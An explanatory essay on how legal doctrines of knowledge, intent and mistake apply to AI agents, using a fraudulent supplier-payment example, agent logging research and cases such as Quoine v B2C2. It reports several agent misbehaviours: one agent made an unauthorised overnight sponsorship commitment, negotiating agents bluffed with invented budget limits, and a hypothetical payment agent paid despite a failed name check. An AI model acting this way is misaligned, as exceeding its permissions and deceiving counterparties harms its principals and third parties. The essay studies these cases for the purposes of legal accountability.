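# What Records of an AI Agent's Beliefs Legal Accountability Would Require

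## What does the law ask about belief, and what is an agent's belief?

Legal responsibility often depends on what an actor believed, where the belief came from and whether it was sensible to act on it. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps, calling tools such as search, email or payment. When an agent causes harm, a court or regulator has to piece together these facts about its beliefs from whatever prompts, retrieved documents, saved notes and company emails survive.

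Suppose a building firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent sends $48,000 to a bank account that a thief controls, and the timber merchant waiting for the money never gets it. The firm looks innocent if the agent took the account number from the firm's own supplier database, which an intruder had altered without leaving any outward sign. The firm looks careless if the number came from an unfamiliar email address and nobody made the phone call that the firm's payment policy, which the agent had fetched, required before any change of bank details. The payment looks like fraud if a manager shares the account with the thief, knows that no timber is coming, and has told the agent to book the payment as timber anyway. The bank's ledger records the same amount, account and time in all three cases.

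### The ladder of mental states

American criminal lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The best-known ranking is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many states have drawn on. A person acts *purposely* when they consciously aim to cause the result, and *knowingly* when they are aware that the relevant facts exist or practically certain that the result will follow. They act *recklessly* when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* when they fail to notice such a risk but should have. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, which is more than the ordinary carelessness that suffices for most civil claims. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness.

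A clerk who lets a payment go through despite suspecting that the timber account is wrong is reckless, while one who never noticed the mismatch is at most negligent. The risk and the conduct are the same in both cases, so the only difference is whether the clerk was aware of the risk.

The meaning of these words also varies from statute to statute. The committee that drafts model jury instructions for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recommends no general definition of "knowingly". Its commentary contrasts a food-stamp case, where the government had to prove the defendant knew that his possession of the stamps was unauthorised, with a contraband-cigarette case, where it only had to prove he knew what the objects physically were. Asking whether a person or an agent acted knowingly therefore requires specifying what they had to know. A log can show that an agent had an account number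 without showing that it had the information that made the number suspect.

Fraud and many related wrongs require *scienter*, meaning guilty knowledge or intent. The leading recent authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). Whistle-blowers accused pharmacies of reporting their higher retail prices to public health programmes as "usual and customary" while offering many customers discounts. The lower courts ruled for the pharmacies because an objectively reasonable reading of the phrase would have permitted this. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that scienter under the False Claims Act depends on the defendant's own beliefs and that actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard is enough. The relevant beliefs are those the defendant held when submitting the claim, not those it formed later. This timing matters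 for agents because an agent asked the next day why it made a payment generates its answer then, not when it made the payment.

### Knowledge a person should have had

The law sometimes treats people as knowing what a reasonably diligent person would have found out, even if they never learned it. This is called *constructive knowledge*, while *actual knowledge* requires real awareness. The distinction decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued the managers of his retirement plans for putting too much money into hedge funds and similar assets. The managers argued that he had sued too late, because the statute allowed three years from the date of "actual knowledge". Their records showed that he had repeatedly visited the website that held many of the disclosures, but he testified that he did not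 remember reviewing them. The Court held unanimously that disclosure alone was not enough and that Sulyma must in fact have become aware of the information, though a court could still infer awareness from circumstances.

Agent logs raise nearly the same problem. An entry may show that the building firm's agent fetched the payment policy, but the software around the model may then have trimmed the document to save space, so that the paragraph about phone calls never reached the model. If the paragraph did reach the model, the comparison with Sulyma is less exact, because an employee can open a page and read none of it, whereas a language model processes all the text in its input. Even then, any given sentence may not have affected what the model did next. A retrieval entry is therefore decent evidence of what was available to the agent but weaker evidence of what it acted on.

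*Wilful blindness* falls between knowing a fact and failing to find it out. The Supreme Court set out its two requirements in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a deep fryer made by SEB, a French company, choosing a model sold abroad that carried no U.S. patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. No direct evidence showed that Pentalpha knew of the patent before its American customer was sued, but the Court held that a jury could still find knowledge from the company's conduct. The Court rejected a looser test, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk would have been enough.

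The Model Penal Code treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, even if the defendant did nothing to avoid confirming it. That helps prosecutors, but the Code also helps defendants by ruling out knowledge if they honestly believe the fact does not exist. Under either approach, a firm that never thought of installing alerts for mismatched accounts has been careless at worst. A firm is in far more trouble if it strongly suspects its agent is paying thieves and switches the alerts off so that nobody has to read them.

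### Proving a state of mind

Courts have never had direct access to belief. The Sixth Circuit's model instruction tells jurors that "no one can read another person's mind" and directs them to what the defendant said and did, and to any other circumstances that bear on the defendant's state of mind. Jurors may also consider whether the defendant intended the natural and probable results of acts committed knowingly.

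Prior warnings are among the most useful circumstantial evidence of what a defendant knew, but they do not always suffice. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, describes two prosecutions with different outcomes. Marjorie Knoller's dogs killed a neighbour after repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs. A jury convicted her of murder, and the California Supreme Court later held that the charge required her to have been aware that she was endangering life. In 2014, prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies and alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had warned it. They dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told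 it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.

Jurors draw such inferences from a lifetime's experience of what people usually think after a warning. Nobody has comparable experience with software. A person who reads "account name does not match" and pays anyway has probably either decided to take the risk or been in on the scheme. An agent that does the same may have given the warning no weight at all, for reasons that would be bizarre in a human clerk. The same method of inference applies to agents, but the rules of thumb it relies on need new evidence.

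How sure a court has to be depends on the kind of case. The default in American civil litigation is *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning more likely than not. This standard applies even to securities fraud, as Justice Kavanaugh noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). Courts require *clear and convincing evidence*, a higher standard, when a statute or the Constitution calls for it, and in some rare cases of government coercion, such as taking away a person's citizenship. Criminal conviction requires proof *beyond a reasonable doubt*. A log that makes it somewhat more likely than not that a manager saw the warning could therefore be enough for the timber merchant to win damages but far from enough to convict the manager.

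The workers who brought that case, a dispute about overtime pay, argued that their employer should face a heavier burden because it controlled much of the evidence, but the Court refused to impose one. Someone harmed by an agent will often be in a similar position, because the other side will hold the logs, and should not expect the standard of proof to change for that reason alone.

### What counts as an agent's belief

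An agent's belief, in the functional sense, is what the agent treated as true when it acted. An agent could have beliefs in this sense without having any experience, so the definition leaves open whether the agent is conscious. Lawyers are used to this separation, since the Model Penal Code's definition of "person" includes a corporation where relevant, and nobody supposes that a corporation has feelings.

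"Treated as true" means that the information affected what the agent did. Suppose the firm's agent has a saved note reading "new bank details confirmed". Whether the note functioned as a belief depends on whether changing "confirmed" to "unconfirmed" would have stopped the payment. In principle, an investigator can test this by replaying the episode with the altered note. One replay proves little, however, because a model may respond differently to identical inputs, and even repeated trials require the original inputs and the same version of the model.

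### One agent run, step by step

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a proposal for handling agents in the law of civil wrongs, breaks a run into steps. The user gives an instruction, and the agent divides it into subgoals, selects tools, evaluates the results and revises its plan as it goes. The careless version of the timber payment might go like this.

**Instruction.** The firm's standing orders and a clerk's request to pay this week's approved invoices reach the model as text, which logging tools commonly save. The request implies that somebody has approved the invoices, and the agent acts on that premise.

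In the retrieval step, the agent looks up the merchant in the supplier database and fetches the payment policy. The record of this step may omit the data the agent retrieved. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a logging system that separates operational records (which functions ran, and when), cognitive records (prompts, replies and any visible reasoning) and contextual records (traffic with outside systems). For a database query, the contextual record includes the query's structure and the number of rows returned. An investigator could learn that the search returned one row but still need the next saved prompt to find out which account number it contained.

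**Memory.** Many agents keep notes between sessions. This one loads the note about the new bank details, which it wrote three weeks earlier after reading the thief's email. The note works as a standing belief, since the agent has no reason to reopen the matter. The current file may contain neither the email nor the note's earlier wording. TRACE, the experimental set-up in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), logs each memory's selection, its insertion into the model's input and any later change, together with the complete input before every model call. Researchers therefore don't have to infer what the agent saw from what it did. But each TRACE run uses a fresh workspace, and an agent that shares an inbox and a database with a whole office is harder to record.

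**Tool result.** The agent submits the merchant's name and the new account number to the bank's checking service, which returns "no match". AgentTrace's operational log stores a summary of each result. If the summary reads "completed" because the check ran without a technical error, the log omits the most important fact of the night, that the name and account number did not match. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the general point that timestamps and status codes do not amount to a record of inputs and results.

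**Reasoning text.** Before acting, the model may write out its reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*. Here it writes that the details are already confirmed and that the mismatch is probably a matter of spelling. This text resembles a stated belief more than anything else in the run does. AgentTrace captures it only when the model's output contains a marked-off reasoning segment. Whether such text reflects what drove the action is a separate scientific question. The remark about spelling also doesn't come from any document. The model presumably picked up the idea in training, and no log of the run will show its source.

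**Action.** The agent calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number. This is the easiest step to prove, because the bank keeps its own record. Whether the agent had authority to pay without a human's approval is a separate fact, so Wang and colleagues treat permissions as their own category of log content.

In designs like these, records of the instruction and the action are fairly likely to survive. Whether a record survives of what happened in between, when the agent formed its belief, depends on whether somebody chose to save full inputs and full results. Wang and colleagues find that even detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. They also cite a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only 21% of companies reported having a mature governance model for autonomous agents.

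### Four questions

*What did the agent treat as true?* In the timber case, it treated the new account as the merchant's. Other cases are less clear. Yao recounts one that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent's messages would show the commitment but not, on their own, whether the agent treated the spending as authorised or never considered whether it was. Yao thinks it is futile for courts to inquire into inner states, and would instead look for the point at which the logged steps departed from the user's task.

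*Where did that content come from?* The firm's agent relied on its own note, which it had based on an email from a thief. Someone who traces the content only as far as the note will conclude that the firm's records confirmed the account.

*Was it reasonable to act on it?* Under the Model Penal Code, a belief is reasonable when the actor is neither reckless nor negligent in holding it. That depends on what other information the actor had, which for this agent included a failed name check and a policy requiring a phone call. The firm would be much easier to defend if the agent had formed the same belief from the same email, but the name check had succeeded and there had been no such policy.

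*Which person or company had the same information?* The "no match" reply arrived at night, and perhaps no employee saw it. The accounts manager may also have received a warning about this thief that afternoon and never passed it to the agent. Even a complete record of the run would not include the warning, because it is in the manager's inbox.

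## Why do an agent's beliefs matter if the agent cannot be sued?

American law treats AI as property, so an AI agent cannot be sued. The same is true of a dog that bites someone, and the injured person sues the owner instead. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) draws this comparison with animals and notes that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying legal personhood to AI. When the building firm's agent pays a thief, the timber merchant will claim against the firm, and the firm may then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. The agent's beliefs can matter only as evidence about the people and companies that can be sued.

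Evidence of an agent's beliefs can be important because the people behind the agent can often say truthfully that they neither wanted nor expected what it did. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues, in Mukherjee and Chang's summary, that opaque AI systems make foreseeability and causation hard to establish. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches further agents that copy masses of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. Most real disputes would be less clear-cut, since a real developer would probably have complaints or worrying test results in its files.

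### Holding people to an objective standard

One response is to stop looking for intentions in the machine. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's 2024 essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, likens AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks for other people. As Gervais and Nay summarize the essay in *The Phantom Agent*, the law in such cases can either ascribe an intention to something that has none or hold actors to an objective standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. For AI, that standard applies to the people who build and use the program.

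An objective standard spares a court from asking what the software meant to do, but the court still needs to know what information the software had. A merchant's argument that a reasonable firm would have made its agent stop after a failed name check fails if the check succeeded, or if the bank's reply never reached the agent. An objective standard also can't settle claims that require actual knowledge, such as fraud. A manager does not commit fraud merely because a reasonable manager would have noticed that the account belonged to a thief.

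### Treating an agent's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay think the law can ascribe intent to an agent's conduct without supposing that the agent has a mind. Courts already do something similar with people. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, Zehmer said he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent. On this view, the law uses intent to assign responsibility, always to a human or corporate principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts.

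Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether agents behave in the ways from which courts infer intent in people. In one, they asked an agent to build a working web server with login checks, then sabotaged the work with missing software packages, file-permission errors, blocked network ports and corrupted settings. They ran fifty trials, randomising the order and severity of the failures. The agent never changed its goal, even when it gave up. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and sometimes switched to another programming language. It finished more often when all four kinds of failure struck at once than when the sabotage was mild. Gervais and Nay suggest that the agent tried small repairs when the obstacles were mild, but had to find a new approach when they were severe.

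The other experiment had two agents negotiate a software licence a hundred times. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code, while the seller's had to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a playbook. The agents reached agreement every time, typically in less than half the permitted rounds, and came up with contract terms that were not in their instructions. They also bluffed, citing budget ceilings and cost constraints that nobody had given them.

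Gervais and Nay say that they tested only some aspects of autonomy and persistence, in controlled settings, and that their results do not represent all AI systems or establish consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering. They count this as further evidence of autonomy, but relying on an AI system for the preliminary evaluation is also a limitation. The finding of no goal changes in fifty trials does not rule out such changes. If the true rate were just under 6%, fifty trials would still produce none about one time in twenty.

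The larger difficulty is that an agent's persistence is good evidence of what it was trying to achieve but weak evidence that it had the facts that made the task wrongful. When a burglar tries the door, then the window, then the skylight, we infer purpose because someone there by accident would have gone home. An agent trained to finish tasks will keep going whether the task is harmless or criminal. The invented budget ceilings are better evidence of what an agent knew. If a buyer's instructions mention no ceiling, the figure did not come from the principal, and an investigator could check whether the agent later offered more than its supposed limit.

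Gervais and Nay derive five factors from this work for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional. A court would consider how much initiative the system took, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. The same conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial.

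They also argue that evidence of this kind makes it harder for companies to deny that they knew the risks, and that a company which declines to stress-test an agent in a high-risk setting may be wilfully blind. The claim about wilful blindness needs more support than they give it. *Global-Tech* requires both strong suspicion and deliberate avoidance, and a firm that simply neglected to test shows neither. A claimant would therefore need emails or meeting notes showing that somebody at the firm already suspected what testing would reveal.

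### Reading the log for the point of departure

Yao argues that courts should not examine inner states, for two reasons. Users' instructions are usually too vague to prove what the users intended, and research into how neural networks work internally is not yet reliable enough to support a court case. Yao proposes that a judge instead identify the specific step that caused the harm and use the log to answer four questions. Yao's main example is Sebastian Heyneman's Davos sponsorship.

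1. Did a human set an overall goal? Heyneman did, when he asked for a speaking slot or meetings.
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end? It probably does, since sponsoring an event is a recognised way into it and the agent was negotiating with people connected to it.
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had? This depends on its settings. A request to arrange meetings does not ordinarily include permission to spend 24,000 Swiss francs.
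4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Yao counts steps that are irreversible, affect third parties, have legal consequences or fall outside the user's ordinary environment. A large sponsorship agreed overnight clearly qualifies.

Yao concludes that the agent chose an unauthorised means to an authorised end, and compares the agent to an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so Heyneman would not be responsible for the sponsorship unless he had controlled or knowingly approved it. Liability could instead fall on whoever let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay, he would share the fault. If no logged chain connects the user's goal to the harm, Yao would treat the agent like an employee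 who has abandoned the job for their own purposes, and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

Gervais and Nay take the opposite approach. They argue that a principal who delegates more discretion takes on more of the risk, and that a firm which presents its agent as authorised to deal should be bound when the other side reasonably relies on that. They differ from Yao partly because Yao is mostly dividing a loss between users and makers, while they are often protecting an outsider who dealt with the agent, but this does not explain the whole disagreement. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that agency law fits at all, because a legal agent must consent to act for the principal and software cannot. Yao acknowledges that the framework is untested against court outcomes.

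Yao's four questions help a court choose between legal doctrines, but they leave out facts it needs to tell an innocent firm from a fraudulent one. If an intruder had silently altered the supplier database before the timber payment, the log would contain a human goal, a sensible chain of steps, a permitted payment and no confirmation. If a manager was working with the thief, the log might look even better, because the manager would willingly have confirmed the payment. The court also needs to know where the account number came from and what the manager knew about it.

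Much of that evidence is the kind Yao wants courts to use. Investigators can often work out what an agent treated as true by looking at the documents it retrieved, its tool results and its later steps, without examining the model's internal activity. Yao's objection applies much more strongly to attempts to prove what a neural network "really" meant.

### Using an agent's predictions as evidence of foresight

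Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine the human choices that shaped the agent. Their framework treats the agent's goals as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight and its safety features as evidence of the care its makers took. They would look for the goals in technical material such as the reward function, which scores a model's behaviour during training. If developers wrote a reward function to get round copyright protection, that would be direct evidence that they meant the system to infringe. A vague goal, such as increasing the number of users, would be much weaker evidence of their intent.

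Suppose the payment agent estimates a 70% chance that the new account is fraudulent, and pays anyway. The estimate shows that the available information was enough to reveal the danger, which helps prove that a reasonable developer would have added a rule to stop such payments. It does not show that anyone at the developer knew about this payment or had ever seen a similar estimate. If engineers had reviewed hundreds of similar runs, the case for actual knowledge would be much stronger.

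The absence of a warning is weaker evidence that a danger was unforeseeable than a warning is that it was foreseeable. An agent may estimate no risk because its developer never trained it to look for fraud, and a company should not be able to make a danger unforeseeable by building a system that cannot detect it.

### Why "the AI did it" is not a defence

A company sued in California over harm allegedly caused by its AI agent can no longer use the simplest defence, that the agent caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026, bars that argument for any civil defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, presented it in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) as a response to cases in which AI had coaxed children into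 self-harm or suicide.

The ban is fairly narrow. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants keep every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. They can also present evidence of *comparative fault*, the share of blame belonging to any other person or entity. In California, the building firm could not defend itself by saying that its agent decided to pay the thief. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the intruder's change to the database, or that the merchant's poor email security let the thief in. Both arguments need evidence of where the agent got the account number.

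Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him promising to resist the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own" and comparing them to a hammer whose user should answer for the damage. He said that companies had often announced that agents had broken loose, but that audit trails later showed "they were instructed to go do things and they did it".

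These were conference remarks and created no new rule. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, infers that companies will now need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Investigators also have to check Ferguson's claim about audit trails case by case, including for the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the Davos incident, an audit trail would certainly contain an instruction, but that instruction was to arrange meetings.

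Calling an agent a tool doesn't make knowledge irrelevant either, as the FTC's handling of Rytr shows. The FTC imposed an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson dissented, and the agency later set the order aside under his leadership. According to Holland & Knight (2026), one reason was that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers would use the tool to break the law.

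### Would strict liability make belief evidence unnecessary?

A legislature could avoid many of these inquiries by making companies pay for the harm their agents cause, whether or not anyone was at fault. According to Yao, David Vladeck argued in 2014 that such strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses, because advanced AI so badly upsets the usual assumptions about principals and agents. The case for it is strong, because victims would not have to reconstruct what an agent did from logs that the defendant controls, and companies could not escape liability by keeping poor logs. Yao accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence is genuinely unavailable.

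The European Union has moved partly in this direction. Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Hennis says it compensates people for injury, damage to their property and the loss of data they do not use for work. A supplier's missing $48,000 does not obviously fit any of these categories.

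American law is less settled. Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which kept it outside strict product liability. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. Mukherjee and Chang caution that the ruling may not help much in cases about purely functional agents, which lack the humanlike features at issue in *Garcia*.

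If someone with a broken leg has a claim that qualifies for strict liability, they can seek compensation without much of the evidence about the agent's beliefs. But courts also have to decide questions other than the victim's compensation.

Some wrongs, including fraud, require knowledge or intent by definition, so no rule about defective products can establish that the manager committed fraud. Hacking law is similar, because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026 that hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to what agents do. If an agent breaks into a website while carrying out a harmless-sounding task, prosecutors have to show what the person who set the task intended. The rules of imputation determine whether a company also counts as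 knowing what its agent had found out.

Belief matters to defences for much the same reason. A manager accused of fraud may argue that the agent had reported the new bank details as confirmed and that the report was believable. The agent's saved note and the email it was based on could support or undermine that defence.

Strict liability also doesn't settle how the companies should divide the cost of compensation. A developer that has compensated the victim may try to recover part of the money from the firm that used the agent. The firm should bear a larger share if the failed name check appeared on the accounts manager's screen and the manager ignored it, but the developer should bear more if its software discarded the warning before anyone could see it.

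Causation can depend on what the system treated as true, even when nobody has to prove fault. Mukherjee and Chang describe an October 2023 accident in which a driverless car made by Cruise struck a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected and tracked the person, but its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, failed to detect that the pedestrian was pinned under the car, and began its routine manoeuvre of pulling over. Without a record of that classification, an investigator might have blamed the sensors and missed the real defect. Similarly, if the payment agent would have ignored a fraud alert, the firm's failure to pass one on did not cause the loss.

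The size of the penalty also often depends on state of mind. Gervais and Nay note that intentional wrongdoing brings broader liability, fewer defences and possible punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant. A firm that made an honest mistake might owe the $48,000. If its manager planned the theft, the firm could owe far more, and the manager could go to prison.

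## When does a mistaken belief excuse an act or undo a contract?

A mistaken belief can be grounds for acquitting a defendant or releasing a party from a contract. A criminal court considers whether the mistake left the defendant without the state of mind that the offence requires. In a contract dispute, the court considers how seriously the mistake affected the bargain, who should bear the risk of it and, often, whether the other side knew of it. AI agents complicate both inquiries, because the defendant may never have seen the information the agent had, and two agents can make a contract without anyone at either company being aware of it at the time.

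### Mistake of fact in criminal law

The treatise chapter *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code* explains that section 2.04(1) of the Code makes a mistake of fact a defence if it negates the mental state required for any element of the offence. This adds nothing to the definition of the offence. If a crime requires the defendant to have known that an account belonged to a thief, a manager who sincerely believed that it belonged to the timber merchant is not guilty, even if the belief was unreasonable. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission also accepts in its draft that an unreasonable mistake can negate purpose or knowledge.

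An unreasonable mistake can also defeat a charge of recklessness if the manager never suspected that the account was wrong. Where negligence is enough for the offence, only a reasonable mistake can defeat the charge.

Some legislatures have added a reasonableness requirement to the general rule. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Ignorance or mistake* (2024) requires both that the mistake negate the mental state and that the defendant "reasonably arrived at the conclusion" behind it. Read literally, the statute could allow someone to be convicted of a knowing crime without knowing the relevant fact. The state's Supreme Court considered this problem in *State of New Jersey v. Ronald Sexton* (1999), a case about a fatal shooting in which the defendant said he thought the pistol was unloaded. The court noted that under the Model Penal Code a mistake need not be reasonable unless the legislature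 has chosen a minimal mental state for the offence. It also noted that most states make the prosecution disprove a mistake beyond a reasonable doubt. In those states, gaps in an agent's records will tend to favour the defendant.

Even when an honest mistake is enough, its reasonableness still matters as evidence that the person really made it. The Australian Attorney-General's Department says in its commentary on the federal criminal code that a claim of mistake is more credible if the mistake would have been reasonable in the circumstances. A manager who claims to have trusted the new bank details is easier to believe if the agent reported them as confirmed than if it reported a failed name check.

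A mistake about the law usually does not excuse an act. According to Just Security, most offences that require knowledge require awareness of the facts, not awareness that the conduct was illegal. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes, a person has no full defence if they would have been guilty of another offence had the facts been as they supposed, although the mistake reduces the grade of the offence. A manager who thought the account belonged to a building inspector expecting a bribe would therefore probably have no full defence.

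In all these versions, the defendant's belief matters, not the agent's. If the manager read the agent's report and believed it, the manager held the same mistaken belief. If the manager never looked at the payment, a charge that requires knowledge fails unless the manager deliberately avoided looking. A negligence charge would then depend on whether a careful manager would have looked, and on what the agent's screen would have shown. If the manager knew the truth, the agent's error is no defence. The same reasoning applies to a person who wrongly believed they had permission to enter a computer system.

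Prosecutors made this kind of distinction between people after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Just Security, they charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, but found no basis for charging the car company or its engineers.

### Mistake in contract law

The usual starting point in American contract law is the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. It defines a mistake as a belief that is not in accord with the facts.

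Section 152 covers *mutual mistake*. If both parties are wrong about a basic assumption of the contract, and the error materially affects the agreed exchange, the party it harms can cancel. For example, the building firm's agent and the merchant's agent might agree on a price for a stack of beams after reading the same inspection report, which lists pine as oak.

Section 153 covers *unilateral mistake*, where only one party is mistaken. That party must also show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it. If the merchant's agent offers $48,000 worth of oak for $480, the firm will struggle to deny that it had reason to know.

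Neither rule helps a party that bears the risk of the mistake under section 154. The contract may assign the risk to that party, or a court may do so because that seems reasonable. A party also bears the risk if it knew that its information was limited but treated it as sufficient. This could be a serious obstacle for companies that use agents, since a firm that lets software buy timber without checking the grade arguably knows that it is acting on limited information. But a firm that sends a human clerk is in much the same position, and it is not thought to accept the risk of every error the clerk makes.

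### Contracts that electronic agents make

American legislators accepted that software could make contracts long before language models existed. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable to that person.

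Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, which Trellis' *Automated transaction* reproduces in Ohio's version, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The official commentary assumes that electronic agents will follow preset programming, but says courts may read the definition of "electronic agent" more broadly if software becomes able to act autonomously.

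The first rule in Section 10, as enacted in the West Virginia Code's *Effect of change or error*, covers transmission errors between parties who have agreed on a security procedure to catch them. Suppose the firm's agent orders 40 beams and a transmission fault changes the number to 400. If the firm followed the agreed procedure and the merchant skipped a check that would have exposed the fault, the firm can avoid the larger order.

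The other rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. A homeowner who types 100 instead of 10 on the merchant's automated sales page can cancel the order if the page had no confirmation screen. Under the Maine Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error*, the homeowner must promptly notify the merchant, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it.

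This rule does not protect people from errors made by their own agents. It would not have helped Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, because he had not mistyped anything into the organiser's software. When two companies' agents deal with each other and no agreed security procedure applies, section 10 leaves the dispute to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

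### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The central question in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) was how ordinary mistake law applies to two computers. The judges knew of no earlier case in which anyone had raised unilateral mistake over algorithmic trading.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also made about 98% of the market-making trades on it, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but did not update the program, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received an error message because the notification setting was off. Over the next six days, the existing orders ran down. On the night of 19 April, because the market was thin, the platform's software flagged two traders, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, as possibly unable to repay the ether they had borrowed,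 and began buying ether on their behalf at the best available price.

The best available price came from B2C2, another trader, whose director Maxime Boonen had written most of its software. When the software found too few orders to calculate a price, it used one that Boonen had typed in, 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, the platform took about 3,092 bitcoin from the two traders' accounts in exchange for 309 ether, although Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

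B2C2 won at trial in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and the Singapore International Commercial Court refused to read an exception for abnormal prices into them. Quoine also argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, but that argument failed at trial and, by four judges to one, on appeal.

In Singapore, a contract is void at common law if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. Equity is more flexible, and lets a court set a contract aside if one party should have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. The trial judge accepted that Pulsar's co-founder had genuinely believed that no trade could happen so far from the market price. The appeal majority held that the traders had wrongly assumed that the platform would not fail. It did not count this as a mistake about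 a term, because the software on both sides had worked as written. An American court might well accept the traders' assumption as a "basic assumption" under the Restatement, but it would then have to decide whether the word "irreversible" had put the risk on them.

The majority then considered what B2C2 had known. The software was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges looked to the state of mind of Boonen, who had programmed it. They considered whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had examined Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the code. The majority extended the period up to the moment of the contract, so a programmer who learns of a mistake and leaves the software running to exploit it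 cannot rely on having been unaware of the mistake when writing the code.

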